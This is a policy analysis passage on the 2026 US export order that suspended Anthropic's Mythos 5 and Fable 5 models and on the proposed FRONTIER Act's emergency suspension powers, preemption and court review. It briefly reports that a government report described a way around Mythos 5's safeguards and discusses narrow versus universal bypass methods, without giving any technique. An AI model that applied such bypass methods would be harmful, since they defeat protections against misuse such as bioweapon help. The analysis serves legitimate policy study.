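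The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and published accounts differ. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that Amazon had given the administration a report on a way to bypass Mythos 5's safeguards, and that the White House was worried about Chinese access to the model. An official gave Axios a similar account without naming Amazon. Anthropic, however, understood the concern to be about Fable 5, which would mean the government withdrew the public model because of its own weakness. If the other accounts are right, Fable 5 may have gone offline mainly because of concerns about the more capable Mythos 5.

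The models came back in stages. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a letter of 26 June that let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* adds that the company had agreed to security commitments.

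Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new restriction. RANE reported that it fell back to the less powerful Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. Some legitimate customers therefore got a weaker product than before the order. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration.

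According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That was a request, as was the administration's earlier attempt to keep Anthropic from releasing its model, and only the June directive had the force of law.

### What the export order required

The Commerce Department has not published its letter, but 9to5Mac quotes a passage that extends the controls to every place abroad and to "all foreign persons within the country". Axios reported that Anthropic would need a licence "for the export, re-export or domestic transfer" of its models. The government formally imposed a licence requirement, and Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve particular foreigners. But the requirement was in practice an order to stop, because the company had no licence when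 it took effect.

Anthropic said only that the government had cited "national security authorities". The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president broad power over exports of sensitive technology. Under the act's regulations, the Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence to export a specific product, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. It used such letters in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the Anthropic directive as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

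Export law can apply inside the United States because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's country. The rule is meant for cases such as an American chip company showing secret designs to a visiting foreign engineer. Under this rule, a letter about exports could bar Anthropic's own foreign staff from using the company's models. Their loss of access could also have made the problem harder to fix if they included engineers who maintained the safeguards.

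It is less certain that letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export. The customer sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The department has long held that a cloud provider does not export its software merely by letting customers run it remotely. Remote access to chips raises the same problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department issued an interim rule in November to close a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. Anthropic could have argued that remote access to a model was outside the law too.

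The government could have argued that when a model explains how to attack a particular system, its replies may transfer controlled technology, wherever the weights are. But that argument would justify restricting only some of a model's answers, and the directive covered all of them. Anthropic complied, so no court considered the question.

The order did not require Anthropic to shut down either model completely. It allowed American citizens to keep using both, and a company with reliable identity checks could have kept serving them. The order therefore gives developers a commercial reason to start checking nationality. If they do, the next order of this kind will cut off foreigners but leave the model on sale in the United States.

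Export control would be seriously weak against a biological attack, because an American citizen can carry one out as well as anyone else. It suits threats from foreign governments much better. It also can't do much about weights that a developer has already published, since the regulations generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain. The directive applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, but it did not stop the company's American employees from using the models or training new ones.

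A company has few ways to challenge such an order. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary form of judicial review, in which a court asks whether an agency acted arbitrarily. A developer could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But an individual who wilfully breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, so few executives would keep a model online to test that argument.

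### Anthropic's objection and the case for the order

Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capabilities shown there. It also said no tester had found a universal method, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a product that "hundreds of millions of people" could use, and that applying such a standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

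The last argument is strong. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such methods. If that is true, no model could pass a test that requires having not even one narrow weakness. The government presumably did not mean to apply such a test, since it left other models on sale. But it never published the test it did apply, so other developers could not learn from the case what they had to fix.

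The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less decisive. It shows that the results in the report were unremarkable, but an attacker might still have got further by using the same method on a more capable model. The government's case rests on that uncertainty. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find universal methods. An official who learns of a partial method and believes a hostile state is interested has some reason to act before anyone knows how far it goes. The government may also have had intelligence it couldn't share with the company.

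The order was also temporary, and Anthropic added protections before it ended. It may have done so because the safeguards needed work, or equally because adding protections was a condition of returning to the market, whatever their merits. Since the letter is unpublished, outsiders have little basis for choosing between these explanations.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The directive had few of these qualities. It may have been a reasonable response to what officials knew on 12 June, but the process gave nobody outside the government a way to check.

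### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for a statutory process. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover every developer, regardless of revenue, that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

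The process has two stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the risk is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. **Final order.** The Secretary makes a written finding, with its factual basis. The order lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding about the facts at that time.

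A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order. The department must then decide within 30 days, show the developer the information it relied on, and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Every order must state what would end it and, if the developer could remove the danger, how to do so. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to work out the government's concern from conversations and a report it believed to be the right one.

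The bill would also cover some cases that the export power does not. An order would apply to Americans as well as foreigners, and normally to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one. The maximum civil penalty would be $10 million for each day of a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

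| | Export order of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A national security concern that the letter did not detail | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| What it can stop | Access by foreign nationals | Development, deployment and internal use |
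| Duration | No published limit; lifted after 18 days | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Role of the courts | No ordinary review of whether the decision was reasonable | Review in a federal court in Washington, but only after a final order |
| Effect on state law | None | Bars state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Status in early December 2026 | Lifted on 30 June | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |

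### How imminent the danger has to be

The bill's threshold, an "imminent catastrophic risk", may be lower than it sounds. The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. Read literally, only the risk has to be present or impending, and the catastrophe itself may be years away. A model with a foreseeable and material chance of helping a terrorist would therefore meet the definition as soon as it went on general sale.

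A developer would reply that this makes "imminent" meaningless, since every catastrophic risk from a released model is a present one. Congress would be unlikely to create an emergency power and then treat every such risk as an emergency. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, seems to read the bill the same way. It praised the bill overall but asked for tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A court might well agree with the developer, although the definition supports the literal reading. The sponsors could settle this by stating how soon the harm must be likely.

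The argument for a high threshold is that a suspension also does harm. It takes a tool away from people who use it for medicine, programming or their own security, and a government that can order one on weak evidence may do so to punish a company it dislikes. But with AI, waiting until harm is close can be too late. The developer can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but it can't take back information a would-be attacker has already obtained from the model, such as a workable plan for a biological weapon.

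The bill makes this trade-off harder than necessary because it sets the same threshold for every restriction. The Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk to order a complete shutdown, and also, for example, to require only that a developer check customers' identities before answering certain biological questions. A lower threshold for targeted safeguards, with the present one kept for full suspensions, would meet much of Fathom's concern without giving officials an easy way to take a model off the market.

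### Private verifiers and the weighing of benefits

For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would add a requirement that falls between publishing a framework and receiving an emergency order. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary within 72 hours.

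An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The federal verifier would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The standard is that the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

A very useful model can meet this standard even with poor safeguards. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the benefits outweigh it. Now suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, saving an expected $5 billion. Because of that saving, a court applying New York's original ban would probably have found it unreasonable to release the model without the safeguard. The federal definition compares only total benefits with total expected losses, so the verifier could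 still approve the release. The sponsors could fix this by also asking whether the developer has taken precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

A poor assessment would not by itself block a release. The bill requires the new Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, so developers might have to repair safeguards. But the only explicit power to stop a model is the Secretary's emergency order.

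### Whether a judge should decide first

Anthropic has drafted its own proposal, under which only a federal judge could suspend a model. This is appealing after the June order, because a judge would have asked the Commerce Department what it had found, whether other models could do the same, and why Americans as well as foreigners had to lose the service. Officials who expect those questions prepare better evidence. Anthropic has an interest in making suspensions harder to obtain, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

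Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could block or review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer's model could therefore be offline for 45 days before any judge considered whether the evidence was sound. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days. If the Act had been law, that episode could have ended before a court had jurisdiction over the order.

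If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court might never review it. The bill forbids a second provisional order over much the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. But even one unreviewed suspension could badly harm a company that had just launched its main product.

Judicial approval needn't be slow, though that is the usual objection to it. American judges issue search warrants at night and can grant temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. A greater difficulty is that a judge would have to assess technical evidence quickly, when even specialists disagree about what a test of a model shows. The judge could well defer to the government, and judicial approval would then add less protection than Anthropic hopes.

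One compromise would be to adapt a rule from US surveillance law. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let the Secretary suspend a model immediately and require a judge to confirm the order within a week. The government could respond to a real emergency as fast as it did in June, and a mistaken order would suspend a model for days rather than weeks. This seems better than either the FRONTIER Act's long wait or requiring a judge's approval before any suspension.

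### Proposals to act before a release

Other federal proposals would apply earlier. Senate talks have covered a duty of care for developers, together with a government power to block models. A duty of care would bind a developer before anyone issued an order, so it could restore at the federal level the legal obligation that New York removed, which was to hold back a model whose release would be unreasonably dangerous. Developers would no doubt repeat Governor Hochul's complaint that such a standard is too vague.

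Another bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model before its release. This would address a problem in California and the EU, where officials may first see a company's test results on launch day. Forty-five days is longer than the minimum the EU Code suggests for most evaluations. But access alone doesn't stop a release. If the board found a serious danger on day 40, someone would still need the power to act on it, and the developer would need a reason to wait.

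Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed her own framework. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026.

The accord on AI that President Trump and leading technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

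### Whether the bill would prevent another export order

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask the court in Washington to declare any such order issued outside that procedure unenforceable. This provision looks like a direct response to what happened to Anthropic.

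The clause might not have protected Anthropic, though, because it covers orders based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could say its concern was Chinese access to an advanced hacking tool, which is an ordinary subject for export control and doesn't depend on a prediction of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company would find it hard to prove otherwise from a letter as vague as the June one.

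Reading "imminent" literally, so that it covers every present catastrophic risk, would help developers. The Secretary could issue emergency orders more easily, but the government would also have to use that procedure, with its hearings and time limits, in more cases. If the word keeps its usual meaning, the emergency power covers fewer cases and more are left to export control. Developers who argue for a high threshold may therefore get more letters like Anthropic's.

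### What would happen to state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this preemption is aimed at.

The bill would require every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, much as California's SB 53 does. Violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day, so a release that breached the framework and stayed online for 30 days could bring $30 million in penalties. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could take part in enforcing the bill.

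The federal duty would improve on California's in one way, by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, which must cover how a company decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. A strict Under Secretary could perhaps require real conditions for withholding a model. But the bill would still let companies rewrite their frameworks and publish the justification within 30 days, so they could avoid those conditions by changing them unless the minimum requirements prevented it.

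The bill might leave room for the strictest kind of state law, which is a plain ban, like the one New York repealed, on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or report, so it doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas. A state licence would be different, because the bill expressly covers approvals that a developer needs before release. Developers would argue that a state ban conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, citing a clause that preserves state rules for users only if those rules place no duties on developers over the release of models. That argument is reasonable, but if Congress wanted to keep states out of release decisions, it could say so directly in the bill.

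The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no expiry date, so it would bind the states until Congress changed it. The clause grew out of a June discussion draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. At a December debate, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year limit on state action, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies with more force to a clause that has no time limit.

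On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, but she had not yet released the full text. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the federal rules would become a floor, and state laws that protect the public better would survive. The same outlet's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That isn't always clear, since New York's deadline for incident reports, for example, might be shorter than the federal one while its penalties are much lower. A state ban on deployment would be easier to judge, because the bill as introduced contains nothing like it.

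The technology industry wants a uniform standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same December debate that inconsistent rules are particularly costly for smaller companies. That is a fair point about many AI laws, but less so about these laws, which cover only developers of frontier models. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure covers state AI laws in general and, as Broadband Breakfast notes, depends on the association's assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI.

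The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers should treat the state laws as binding until Congress or a court displaces them. Federal pressure may still lead states to weaken their laws. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on the suits against it.

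### The bill's prospects

Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the full House could vote on it in December. At that time, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to committee on 23 July. The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

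Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is then in line to chair the House committee with the main responsibility for the bill, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). This helps Trahan's version, but President Trump could veto it. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a floor that leaves stricter state laws in place. The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. A federal power to halt models will therefore need Republican votes or a compromise with Trump, who would be giving up some of his own freedom to act.

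### The test case under the export power and the FRONTIER Act

If the hypothetical developer is already selling its model and the Commerce Department learns that the safeguards against biological misuse fail in 8% of attempts, the department could send a letter like the one Anthropic received. It might have a firmer legal basis than it had with Anthropic, because the export regulations specifically let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will contribute to biological weapons. The developer could still dispute whether remote use of a model is an export.

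The company's European sales would have to stop at once. In California and New York, the outcome would depend on whether the company could tell Americans from foreigners. If it couldn't, it would probably shut down the whole service, as Anthropic did. If it could, it might keep selling to Americans, and an American attacker would face the same weak safeguards as before. The letter would not affect the rival's model unless the department wrote to the rival too.

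The FRONTIER Act would give the government a better tool. The developer's training run of 3 x 10^26 operations makes it a frontier developer. Suppose that it releases the model on 1 March 2028, with the bill in force as introduced, and receives a provisional order two days later. The order could keep the model from the general public until the safeguards fail in fewer than 1% of attempts, but leave it available to vetted laboratories. The timetable would then look like this:

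- 13 March: last day for the developer to request a hearing.
- 12 April: latest date for the department's decision, if the developer waited until the last day.
- 17 April: the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one.

If the Secretary issued a final order on 15 April, the developer could go to court for the first time, six weeks after losing most of its customers. The order would remain in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. If the developer ignored the order, the civil penalty of $10 million a day would exceed its maximum EU fine of $60 million within a week.

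The developer's best argument would be that a rival already sells a similar model, because the bill counts help with a biological weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". But the same definition excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. A court should read the two passages together and reject the argument, since otherwise the first company to release a dangerous model would make every later release lawful. The sponsors would be wise to include the words about foundation models in both passages.

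The Secretary would still have to learn about the 8% failure rate in time. The company had $2 billion in revenue last year and may well be too small to need a government-licensed verifier. In that case, nobody would have a duty to refer the model within 72 hours. The Secretary's first warning would probably be the company's transparency report, which the company could publish on the day of release.
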